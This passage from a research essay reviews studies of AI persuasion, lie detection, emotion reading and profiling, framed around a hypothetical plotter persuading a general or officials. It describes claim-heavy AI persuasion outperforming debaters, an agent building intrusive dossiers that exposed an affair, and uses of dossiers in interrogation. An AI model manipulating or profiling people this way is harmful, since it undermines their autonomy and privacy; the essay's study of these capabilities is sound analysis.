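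Coaching addressed that last problem. The debaters could practise against the AI, review their own record, and see what the AI would have written at important moments in their past conversations. The AI's lead within each experiment, which is the fairest comparison, was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the experiments.) The debaters apparently learned something but remained well behind.

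What did close the gap was slowing the AI down. An unrestricted AI message averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. The researchers therefore built a constrained AI that delayed its replies and wrote short ones. Since the models kept missing the length they were given, the researchers reset the target every day with the rule

next target = (debaters' mean − *p* × AI's mean so far) / (1 − *p*)

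where *p* is the share of conversations already completed. Suppose the aim is 51 words and the AI has averaged 61 over the first 40% of conversations. The next target is then (51 − 0.4 × 61)/0.6, or about 44 words, which brings the overall average back to 51 if the AI complies. By the end the constrained AI was averaging 55 words and 92 seconds. It finished 4.2 points behind the unrestricted AI, almost exactly level with the coached debaters.

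The AI matched coached world championship debaters, who are very strong opponents, at their own pace, so speed is not its only strength. It outperformed them when it could write faster and send longer messages than any human typist can.

### Winning by volume

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let the AI make more fact-checkable claims, which they call the claim-density account. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was equally strong among the human groups alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and humans. Humans were an estimated 0.9 points behind, with an interval from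 3.0 points behind to 1.1 ahead.

The persuadees' ratings fit this account. Constraining the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned from it by about 12 points each on a 100-point scale. Their sense that it understood them fell by only about 7 points, and they found the constrained AI more human than the unconstrained one.

Thirteen averages can't prove a cause. The constraint both shortened and delayed the messages, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. An AI limited to 55 words also has less room to explain a claim or answer an objection. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which makes length alone a less likely explanation.

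The earlier contests only partly fit the account. Liu and colleagues found that Claude wrote about five times as many words per question as its human rivals, which fits, but they linked its success to absolute words such as "completely" and "totally". In the later contests the AI used fewer of these words than the humans and still won. Volume also can't explain the results of the debates run by Salvi and colleagues. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents, yet it beat them when it had a personal profile of its opponent.

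If the account is right, more claims should bring diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 gained the AI 4.2 points. That is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling added about 2.6 points. If the pattern continued, 74 claims would add another 2.6 points, and 148 would add 2.6 more. The pattern has to break down at some point because the persuadee has to read all the claims. It would presumably break down much sooner in speech, since a listener cannot skim.

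Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims would persuade people, but they cannot tell from their data which are correct. Each claim might add a little, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. If so, a persuader who can make 37 points doesn't need to know which one will work, whereas a friend who knows the person well might need only one. That would also help explain why personalisation has added so little in these experiments.

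Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and the number of accurate claims predicted the results less well than the total number of claims did. Persuadees were also bad at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A general whose staff could check what he heard would be better protected, at least if he had time to ask them.

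The human persuaders may have chosen the wrong approach. They reported relying mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions in 71% of their conversations, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the ones in which they relied on facts. In these chats, the supposed human advantages of warmth and careful listening did not make up for the humans making fewer claims.

### Signing and giving

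People can change their opinion in a survey without having to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a real decision by asking people to sign genuine petitions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to pig welfare, by entering their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, but the study included no human persuaders for comparison.

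The second experiment compared eight strategies. Packing the conversation with information about the issue had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points, though it was among the best strategies for changing opinions. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act reached 21.2 points, and a combined strategy, in which the model could choose among all the techniques, reached 23.7. Across the strategies, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing (r = 0.18), and they warned that studies of opinions alone may give a misleading picture of what AI can get people to do.

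The warning is reasonable, though eight strategies are too few to show that the two effects are unrelated. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.18 from eight points is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The differences between groups are more informative. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. So the AI was persuading in two different ways, by winning over doubters and by getting sympathisers to act. An official who is inclined to sign the order but keeps putting it off needs the second kind of persuasion, and 37 facts about the order may not be the best way to provide it.

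The fourth expert contest measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues asked a canvassing firm, AppcoUK, which cause its staff were best equipped to raise money for, and settled on Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers then talked with each persuadee, who could afterwards donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave more.

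The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. This differs from the strategy that had come last with the petitions, which gave facts about why the cause matters, so the two results don't contradict each other. The donation result suggests that the AI's advantage extends beyond winning arguments about policy, although no constrained AI took part, so Claude's speed may have helped here too. Persuadees rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven techniques the researchers asked about, including ones Claude had not been told to use. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything about their partner more highly.

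Linch objects that gifts of a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. AppcoUK's record supports him. Between 2016 and 2023, the firm's canvassers raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors who were giving their own money, or about £36.50 each. In the experiment, the canvassers had to type their appeals, and they were asking people to give up part of a small bonus they had just received.

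### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the persuadees again, and 2,782 of those who had discussed policy gave their opinions, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations from a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

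Most of the AI's effect and most of its lead were therefore temporary. Opinions formed in response to a rapid series of claims faded no faster than opinions formed in a slower conversation with a person. Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as people telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, which suggests that much of the fading happens early.

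How much this matters depends on how long the persuasion has to last. A persuader who needs an official's signature tonight can ignore what the official will think next spring, but one who needs officers to stay loyal through the winter would have to keep talking to them. An AI system can do that more cheaply than a human, but nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people learn to discount them, as they did in the quiz.

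### Would a more gifted human have won?

None of the human persuaders in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the AI. But there were only a few hundred of them, and great manipulators are rare. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore estimated how much ability varies within each class of persuader, to work out how good an exceptional member would be.

The AI's average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points. Subtracting its pooled lead of 4.6 leaves about 9.3 for the average elite debater. The researchers put the standard deviation of ability among debaters at 0.7 points. If ability follows a bell curve, a one-in-a-million debater is 4.75 standard deviations above the average and would have an effect of

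9.3 + 4.75 × 0.7 ≈ 12.6 points,

which is still below the AI. Even the best of eight billion such debaters, at 6.3 standard deviations, would reach only about 13.7. On these figures no human would ever have won.

These figures are much less certain than they look. The estimated spread among debaters was zero, and the researchers substituted 0.7, the figure for all classes together. A true spread of zero is implausible, but an estimate of zero could easily arise by chance. The 56 debaters had 1,030 conversations, or about 18 each. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average for one debater is uncertain by 20/√18, or 4.7 points. With that much noise, the study could easily miss a true spread of 2 points, and a spread of only 4.6/4.75, or about 1 point, would be enough for the one-in-a-million debater to match the AI.

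The tournament winners show how much depends on this number. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 0.09% of people in that class would beat the AI. On a bell curve, 0.09% of people lie more than 3.1 standard deviations above the average, so the AI's lead of 5.6 points implies a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A one-in-a-million member of this class would then reach 8.3 + 4.75 × 1.8, or nearly 17 points, and beat the AI comfortably. But the tournament winners were less persuasive than the debaters on average, so it would be odd if their class were more likely to produce someone who could beat the AI. More likely, the experiments are too small to measure the spread in either class.

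The bell curve assumption is also weak, because the abilities that make a great manipulator may multiply. A bell curve is a natural assumption when many small influences add together. But someone who reads people well, stays calm, remembers everything and has no scruples could be far more effective than the sum of those traits suggests. That would produce a distribution with a long upper tail, as with incomes, where the top is much further from the middle than a bell curve would predict. A sample of 56 debaters contains almost no information about such a tail.

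Even a perfect measurement would describe only the spread of ability at this task. In a 14-minute typed chat about an assigned policy, talented people don't have much room to outperform each other. If the number of claims largely decides the result, a human persuader is limited by how fast she can think of claims and type them. Lyndon Johnson's gift for trading favours would have helped little here, because he couldn't have offered the persuadee anything.

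The format also limits the AI. It could not remember the person from an earlier month, broker a deal or talk to their colleagues at the same time. A longer, freer contest would give both sides more ways to persuade, and it isn't obvious which would gain more. The people being persuaded also earned about £12 an hour for their attention, and the measured effects of political persuasion are usually much smaller outside the laboratory.

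Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and that messages between friends can be unusually effective. A general might do what a close friend asks even if the friend types slowly and knows few relevant facts.

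## Tests of reading people, and whether that skill needs a body

A friend who wants to influence the general has an advantage because she knows which of his objections he means, and that he goes quiet once he has made up his mind. But the chatbots that beat the debaters knew almost nothing about the people they talked to, and in earlier experiments personal details added little to an AI's persuasiveness. According to an abstract reproduced by OpenTrain, an online catalogue of AI papers, persuasion can work without explicit reasoning about the other person's mind, for example through rhetoric, and language models excel at this kind of persuasion.

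But making every possible point is a poor way to persuade an official who will read one message before the evening. A persuader with one attempt has to know what the official believes, wants and is hiding. The combination and simulation arguments both assume that an AI system can find this out.

### Questioning someone who may lie

AISI ran a guessing game of 5,060 conversations in which humans and 35 AI models tried to discover a personal fact about someone who might lie about it. As an invented example, suppose the fact is whether the person has ever been married. If half of the people lie, trusting every answer makes the guesser right only half the time, no better than chance. To do better, the guesser has to ask about things a liar hasn't prepared for and notice which answers are inconsistent.

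AISI's Anna Gausen said in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that AI systems are superhuman at extracting secret information. She based this on deceptive games with 16,000 people, who had an incentive to withhold the information if they thought their partner was an AI. An AI system could therefore succeed either by questioning people skilfully or by passing for a human. Gausen gave no scores and did not describe the humans she compared the systems with, so "superhuman" may only mean better than ordinary participants. Nobody seems to have run the game with experienced interrogators.

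In other games, AI systems have been better at discovering secrets than at keeping them. In The Chameleon, all but one of the players know a secret word, and each gives a clue to it. The remaining player, the Chameleon, tries to guess the word, while the others try to identify the Chameleon without giving the word away. According to the Center for Autonomy at UT Austin's *Study Shows Strategic Weakness in AI During Deception Games* (2025), AI Chameleons guessed the word about 87% of the time. The AI players protecting the word won only 6% of their games, though even minimal cooperation should have won them about 23%.

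*SocialGym* (2026) tested ten models in six games with hidden roles. In at least one game, nine of the ten were not reliably better than chance at identifying their opponents. But some of the models were very small, and the three from OpenAI did better in Resistance, a game where the leader tries to choose a team with no spy on it. Their teams included a spy 43% to 53% of the time, compared with 79% for teams chosen at random.

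Models seem to do better at such games when a separate program keeps track of the evidence. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) used a language model to talk and a probabilistic model to estimate which side each player was on. The combined system won 67% of its games against humans at Avalon, another game of hidden traitors. For example, if two out of six players are traitors, each player starts with a one in three chance of being one. If traitors vote for a suspicious team twice as often as loyal players do, a vote for that team raises a player's chance to one in two. This calculation doesn't require seeing anyone's face, and a computer can do it for forty officers at once.

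### Emotions and beliefs on paper

AI's largest leads over humans are on written tests of emotional understanding. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) found leading models beat humans on five tests of emotional intelligence, averaging 81% to the humans' 56%. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) describes two tests of this type. In one, the test-taker reads 42 situations and decides what the person in each would feel. In the other, the test-taker reads 44 short accounts of people who are angry, sad, afraid or disgusted and picks the best action in each case.

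AI systems can also do well with pictures. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, people see a photograph of a pair of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) gives GPT-4o's score on a multiracial version as 83%, against a human average of 62% with a standard deviation of 13 points. If human scores follow a bell curve, about one person in twenty would do as well or better, since GPT-4o scored 1.6 standard deviations above the average. The pooled judgements of a human crowd also beat the AI. Results on whole faces were less clear. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that the best models outscored even the most capable human group at explaining bluffs and white lies in written stories, but that the performance of two leading models of the time varied a lot from one emotion to another when reading facial expressions.

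Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others know, believe and want. Psychologists usually test it by asking what someone with a false belief will think or do. In one version, a bag labelled "chocolate" is full of popcorn, and Sam, who has never seen inside, reads the label. Children pass if they say Sam expects chocolate, and most do by about age five.

Early results for language models varied widely. In the comparisons collected in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), GPT-4 performed about as well as six- and seven-year-olds on one set of tests, scored about ten points below adults on another, and matched or exceeded adults on a third. Small changes to a story could also cause errors. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. *Understanding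 Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that traced many errors of this sort to gaps in what models know about the world rather than to an inability to represent beliefs. A model that has only read about transparent bags may fail to infer that Sam can see the popcorn, even if it can represent what she believes.

A model that can describe what someone thinks can't necessarily use that information. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, therefore designed tasks in which models had to act on what others knew. Models released before mid-2025 failed all of them. Newer ones matched humans at modelling other people's knowledge and beliefs, but even the best could not model their own without first writing out their reasoning. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether a model could give others a particular belief through its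 actions, without talking to them. GPT-5 did better than the human participants, according to Prolific, a company that recruits people for research. A coup plotter needs a similar skill, since one visible troop movement can convince every general that the others have already joined.

These improvements have been fast, and a sceptic who relies on the popcorn result is about three years out of date. But written tests leave out much of the work of reading a person. The story's writer has already picked out the details that matter, while the official's remark about her daughter's school comes mixed in with two hours of other talk. The people in the stories aren't trying to fool the reader. The right answer is usually the one experts or most people chose, so these tests reward knowing how people typically feel, and the general may not be typical. In a real conversation, the reader can also ask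 questions to learn more, but he risks giving away what he is after.

Scores fall when test-writers put some of this difficulty back. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on emotions that people express openly and on emotions that they hide. No model scored above 38.3% in English on the hidden ones. In one example, a senior employee calls a younger colleague's proposal immature without giving reasons, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models interpreted the reply as hurt, but the intended answer was dislike, so a persuader who made the same mistake would comfort someone who was preparing to argue.

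Lv and colleagues report no human scores for comparison, so people might find these items hard too. GPT-5 identified 57.6% of hidden emotions in Chinese but only 31.9% when the same items were in English. English is the language it knows best, so the gap probably arises because some answers depend on Chinese ways of expressing displeasure that are lost in translation.

Their other finding, that recognising an emotion and responding to it well were different skills, seems more reliable. GPT-5 had the second-best recognition score in both languages, yet it came last of the nine models in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. When a woman described an anniversary dinner to which her husband had come late and without a present, GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and then listed communication strategies.

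A better way to test skill at reading people is to compare the reader's guesses with what those people say they felt. *AttuneBench* (2026) does this by having people mark how their own mood changed during a conversation. In a pilot, three human readers predicted those changes better than any of the models did. The pilot covered only seven conversations, so it is weak evidence, but its result contrasts with multiple-choice tests, where AI leads by a wide margin.

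### Knowing one person well

For the simulation argument, the feelings of the one person the system has to persuade matter more than the average person's. *Before You Say It* (2026) tested whether language models could predict what a particular person would say next from recordings of their everyday conversations. An AI judge gave the predictions an average score of 0.46 when the model had no history of the person, 0.50 when it had all their past conversations, and 0.60 when it first extracted the person's habits from those conversations. No spouse or old friend made predictions for comparison, so we can't tell whether the models did better than someone who knows the person well.

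The system may be able to find a person's history without being given it. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, built an AI agent that compiles a dossier on a person from publicly searchable sources. Such agents matched professional investigators on intrusive questions about consenting volunteers' family, relationships and whereabouts, at an eighteenth of the cost. The volunteers rated their dossiers as highly accurate and guessed that each would take about 30 hours of human work. In one case the agent worked out a home address from the letters and number in a family's email domain. In another it found that the dates of two relationships overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed an affair they had thought was well hidden.

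The chatbots in the persuasion experiments had no comparable dossier. Knowing facts about someone's life isn't the same as knowing what will influence them, but a manipulator who has learned of an affair may need little more insight.

### How much the face gives away

A human manipulator in the room can watch the official's eyes and hear her hesitate. Research on lying suggests that this is less of an advantage than most people would probably guess, especially for catching lies.

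*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether someone was lying. They were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe each other. They were also better at judging lies they could hear than lies they could only see.

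*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) gives two common explanations for such poor results: people have mistaken ideas about how liars behave, and the real signs of lying are faint. Across dozens of countries, the most common belief about liars is that they avoid eye contact. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) examined 158 possible signs in *Cues to Deception* and found practically no connection between eye contact and lying, though liars did tend to give fewer details and tell stories that made less sense. Hartwig and Bond (2011) argued in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?* that faint signs are the bigger problem, because people's judgements follow the useful signs better than their stated beliefs do. If so, a perfect camera would not help an AI system much, because there is little for it to pick up.

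Words alone carry at least as much information about lying as people usually manage to extract from the whole person. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies by computer from text or transcripts. They put the average accuracy at 74.4%, with an interval from 71.2% to 77.4%. To compare this with research on single cues, they converted the size of each cue's effect into an accuracy with the formula

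accuracy = Φ(*g*/2)

where *g* is the gap between liars and truth-tellers in standard deviations and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point. The number of details that someone else could check has a *g* of 0.49, which works out at 59.7%. Combining many weak cues gets a program further than any one of them.

Large language models did no better than older methods, and careful hand-coding by humans also reaches about 70%. Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy can't exceed 70–75% under the field's current research practices. Even these figures may overstate the programs' accuracy, because only about an eighth of the research reports used statements whose truth anyone could verify, and predicted accuracy was 62% for data from offline experiments.

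An accuracy of 74.4% is also less useful than it sounds. Suppose four of the general's forty officers are plotting against him, and a program with this accuracy for both liars and truth-tellers assesses all forty. It would catch about three of the plotters and wrongly accuse about nine of the 36 loyal officers. If the general arrested all twelve, about three-quarters of the arrests would be mistakes, and these would probably turn more officers against him.

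Lies are easier to detect when the questioner has evidence the liar doesn't know about. Hartwig and colleagues (2006), in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*, trained police recruits to hold back their evidence, let the suspect tell the whole story, and only then ask about the points the evidence covered. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence without realising it. Trained recruits judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for untrained ones. An AI system that had already compiled a dossier on the official could use the same method in a typed chat.

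People aren't much better at catching machines. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a detective game, open to the public in Italy for three days, in which players had to detect a deceptive AI. They were right in 56.6% of 415 sessions. The deceptive AI gave shorter, more hesitant and less helpful answers, but the players failed to use these clues.

### Words, voice and picture compared

Catching lies is only one part of reading people. Research on empathic accuracy measures how well people can tell what someone else is thinking or feeling from moment to moment. In the usual method, developed by the psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues, researchers film a person in conversation. The person then watches the film, stops it wherever they remember having a thought or feeling, and writes down what it was. Other people watch the film up to each stop and guess what the person wrote, and raters score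 how close the guesses are.

This makes it easy to take away one channel at a time. Hall and Schmid Mast (2007), in *Sources of Accuracy in the Empathic Accuracy Paradigm*, gave people the full film, the sound alone, a transcript, or the picture without sound. The words contributed most to accuracy, followed by tone of voice and then the picture, though people with only the picture still did better than chance. Gesn and Ickes (1999) found much the same with films of therapy sessions, where people who only heard the sessions did nearly as well as people who could also see the client. Kraus (2017), in *Voice-Only Communication Enhances Empathic Accuracy*, found in five experiments that people read emotions better from the voice alone than from voice and face together. One explanation is that people control their faces better than their voices, so the face can be a distraction.

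A reader limited to text therefore loses something by not hearing the voice, and probably much less by not seeing the face. This conclusion has limits. The people in these films were talking, often about their own feelings, so their words were informative. If an official says "fine" and looks at the door, someone reading the transcript learns almost nothing. Transcripts of speech also include the false starts and half-finished sentences that people delete when they type. And watching a film doesn't test the skill of saying something to see how the other person reacts, which is a large part of what a good negotiator does face to face.

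Familiarity can matter more than the channel. Stinson and Ickes (1992) found that male friends inferred each other's thoughts about 50% more accurately than male strangers did, apparently because they knew about the events in each other's lives that the thoughts referred to. Such knowledge can come from a dossier or years of messages, though a friend will also know things that neither man ever wrote down.

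### Must a reader of people have a body?

All this concerns what information a reader gets. Some psychologists and philosophers make a deeper objection, which is that the information would mean nothing to a reader who had never had a body. Embodied simulation theory is the most detailed version. The neuroscientist Vittorio Gallese and the philosopher Alvin Goldman, among others, developed it after the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches someone else perform it. For a frightened face, the theory goes like this:

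1. The observer sees the face, and the observer's brain prepares the movements that would produce the same expression.
2. The observer's own face may move slightly, and the brain registers the movement or what it would feel like.
3. This sets off a faint version of the fear itself.
4. The observer recognises the feeling as fear and attributes it to the other person.

There is some evidence for this theory. Neal and Chartrand (2011) found that people who had received Botox, which weakens the facial muscles, were slightly worse at reading emotions from photographs of eyes than people who had received a cosmetic filler, which doesn't, though the groups were small. GPT-4o's score on photographs of eyes counts against the strongest form of the theory, because GPT-4o has no facial muscles. A defender could reply that the model learned its labels from people who did have faces, and that the theory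 is about how humans acquire the skill. Researchers can't test that by raising a child without a body, but some people grow up without something that this theory or a related one says is necessary.

People with Moebius syndrome are born with paralysed faces, so they can see expressions but have never made them. Rives Bogart and Matsumoto (2010) found that 37 people with the syndrome recognised facial expressions in photographs as well as 37 people without it. Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020) used more demanding tests and found that some people with the syndrome performed normally and others did not. The poor scores are hard to interpret because the syndrome often restricts eye movements too, but the normal scores show that a person can learn to read faces without ever having moved their own. Supporters of the theory can still say that the brain skips the first two steps and produces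 the feeling directly, but that version doesn't require a moving face, and it leaves unclear which part of the body is needed.

Children born blind never see a face, a gesture or where someone is looking, so studying them helps show how much reading people depends on vision. They often pass false-belief tests years later than sighted children, but the delay does not seem to be permanent. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of adults blind from birth as the adults listened to stories about what people believed. The same regions were active as in sighted adults, even when a character in the story learned something by seeing it. Bedny and colleagues (2019) found that blind adults understand the differences between verbs such as "peek" and "stare" much as sighted adults do. They must have learned those differences mostly from how people talk, which is also how a language model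 learns them.

Deaf children provide the clearest evidence about language. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, many of whom can't sign when the child is born, so these children often get little conversation in their first years. A few have deaf parents who sign to them from birth. Neither group can hear, and both see faces, make facial expressions and play with other people, so a difference between them probably comes from language. Peterson and Siegal (1995) found that about two thirds of a group of late-signing children aged 8 to 13 failed a false-belief test that hearing children pass at four or five. Schick and colleagues (2007) tested 176 deaf children and found that those who had signed from birth did as well as hearing children, but those with hearing parents were behind. The gap remained on tests that required very little language, so the children who were behind weren't simply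 misunderstanding the questions.

Something similar happened among adults in Nicaragua, where deaf people created a new sign language from the late 1970s onwards. Its first signers grew up with few signs for thinking or knowing, and the younger people who learned it later had more. Pyers and Senghas (2009) found that the older group did worse on false-belief tests, despite having many more years of experience with other people. Two years later, members of the older group had learned more signs for mental states and their scores had improved.

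All of these people have bodies. A person with Moebius syndrome has felt her heart race, and a blind baby knows his mother's arms and voice. Deaf children who learn to sign late have already had years of shared meals, quarrels and games. Each person lacks one channel but can use others to make up for it, so these cases can show that a particular channel isn't essential, but not that someone could do without all of them. It might be that people need at least one route into social life to learn to read others, and that any one is enough.

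Language models have more words for thoughts than anyone, all learned from people with bodies, whereas the first Nicaraguan signers had bodies, families and jobs but few such words. Learning from these words seems to help models a lot in working out what someone knows or believes, which is where the deaf children's experience suggests that language matters most. It may help less with feelings that people hide and seldom put into words, because there is less to read about them.

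## What people gain from voice, video and meeting in person

A manipulator who meets the official in person can watch her, but he also wants her to hear his voice, see his face and feel his presence. Researchers have measured how much each of these helps human persuaders, often by delivering the same words through different channels. The gains have been small for changing what people think but sometimes very large for getting them to do something.

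### Hearing instead of reading

People tend to think that those who disagree with them are not very bright, and hearing an opponent speak weakens this impression. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) filmed six people explaining their strong views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Another 297 people watched a speaker on video, listened to the audio or read a transcript, then rated the speaker on traits such as rationality and refinement, on a scale from −3 to 3. Among those who disagreed with the speaker, the average rating was 0.06 for the transcript, 0.63 for audio and 0.82 for video. Ratings were 0.55 standard deviations higher for audio than for the transcript, but the further gain from video could easily be due to chance.

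In two more experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign, with 607 and 851 raters, the gain from voice was 0.46 and 0.36 standard deviations. This time the speakers also typed out their case, and opponents rated the typed version about as low as the transcript. So the transcripts' low ratings weren't just due to speech looking awkward on paper.

Schroeder and colleagues also measured persuasion in the experiment with 607 raters, and found that speakers scored 0.29 standard deviations higher with opponents who heard them than with those who read their words. They call this result preliminary. Two of their four questions asked how hard the speaker had thought and how rational the speaker's beliefs were. The researchers already knew that hearing a voice improved similar ratings, and a speaker can seem thoughtful without changing anyone's mind. The other two questions asked people to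 judge for themselves how persuasive the message was and how much it had changed their beliefs. The experiments used only six, eight and ten speakers, so a few good talkers could have strongly influenced the results.

A poor voice can make a worse impression than text alone. Opponents who heard the text-to-speech software of the time read out the transcripts rated the speakers lower on warmth and related traits than opponents who read the transcripts themselves.

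In a negotiation, the timing of speech may matter too. Curhan and Pentland (2007), in *Thin Slices of Negotiation*, recorded 56 pairs of business students, one playing a middle manager and the other a vice president who had to approve the manager's transfer. Each pair had up to 45 minutes to settle eight issues, including salary and holidays. A computer measured four features of the first five minutes: how much each person talked, how far each controlled when the other spoke, how much their pitch and volume varied, and how often they exchanged very short remarks such as "OK?" and "OK!". In the 50 pairs they analysed, these features accounted for 30% of the variation in how well individuals did.

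Vice presidents got better deals when they talked more, and managers got better deals when there were more short exchanges. In both roles, people whose pitch and volume varied a lot got worse deals, perhaps because they sounded as though they needed a deal.

The 30% is probably too high for new negotiations, because Curhan and Pentland fitted their model to the same 50 pairs whose results it explains. *Zooming Out on Bargaining Tables* (Di Stasi, Templeton and Quoidbach, 2024), a larger study, supports part of their finding. It analysed 239 recordings of video negotiations between 380 people and found that those who spoke more, faster and with fewer pauses tended to get better deals, while those who interrupted were less well liked. According to Esade's *The conversation dynamics that can make or break a deal*, speaking time was the best predictor of a good deal, but the researchers acknowledge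 that people who talk more may just be better prepared. Neither team asked anyone to change how they spoke, so we don't know whether a quiet negotiator would gain by talking more.

### Seeing the speaker

Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, tested 72 clips on 7,609 Americans. Two-thirds of the clips were political advertisements, and the rest were widely watched YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned people to watch the clip, read a detailed transcript or see nothing.

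Compared with text, video mainly made people more likely to believe that something had happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders really had called for free public college. It raised this belief by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips, but raised agreement with the message, such as the view that college should be free, by only 0.08 and 0.11. The largest gain in agreement for any clip was smaller than the smallest gain in belief.

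Whether the gain in agreement is "minimal" depends on the comparison. Watching an advertisement had roughly twice the effect of reading its transcript, which moved people by only 0.07 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing. But if answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the extra 0.08 is 2 points. That might matter to a campaign with millions of viewers, but it would not much help someone who has to persuade one general. Wittenberg and colleagues also suspect that they overestimated the advantage of video, since a transcript is a dull way to read an argument and a good article might do better. In Wittenberg's *Is the Medium Still the Message?* (2023), a dissertation extending this work, both viewers and readers still showed some persuasion several days later.

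Video's advantage in being believed could matter more in a crisis. If a plotter wants a general to believe that the third brigade has joined the rebels, a video of the brigade's commander announcing it would probably be more convincing than a typed report.

A clip can't answer questions or otherwise respond to the viewer, and many people think those responses are the point of talking face to face. Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested one part of this in *Listen for a change?*. Trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement to the other person's views.

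The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but it didn't make the story more persuasive. This weakens one common reason for expecting a face to help, that people open their minds to someone warm and attentive. Good listening might still help persuade people over months, when they can choose whether to meet again. Everyone in the experiment spoke by video, so it didn't measure what video adds to text.

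### Asking in person

The difference between channels is much bigger for requests. In *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), 45 students each asked ten strangers at their university to fill in a questionnaire, either in person or by email, using nearly the same script. On average, 7.15 of the ten agreed in person and 0.21 by email. The students had expected about five to agree in either case.

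The ratio of 34 to one probably has as much to do with how people treat email as with what a body adds, since someone who never opens a message hasn't refused the request. In a second experiment, strangers who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar were asked to proofread a document for free as well. On average, 5.43 out of seven said yes in person and 2.43 by email, a ratio of only about 2.2 to one. Everyone whose answer counted had read the request, so a large part of the original gap may have come from unread or forgotten messages.

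Even the smaller ratio is uncertain. Only 44 of the 210 people due to answer by email did so. Roghanizad and Bohns filled the group to 210 by drawing repeatedly from those 44, so they counted each person nearly five times on average. They report that the raw answers support the same conclusions, but the repeated counting makes the result look more precise than it is.

*Ask for help face-to-face, not via phone or email* (Reynolds, 2022) describes a later experiment by the same researchers, in which each participant asked five friends to proofread half a page. Asking in person worked significantly better than asking by video call, audio call, or recorded video or audio message. In another experiment, audio and video calls both worked better than email.

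### At the door, by telephone and by post

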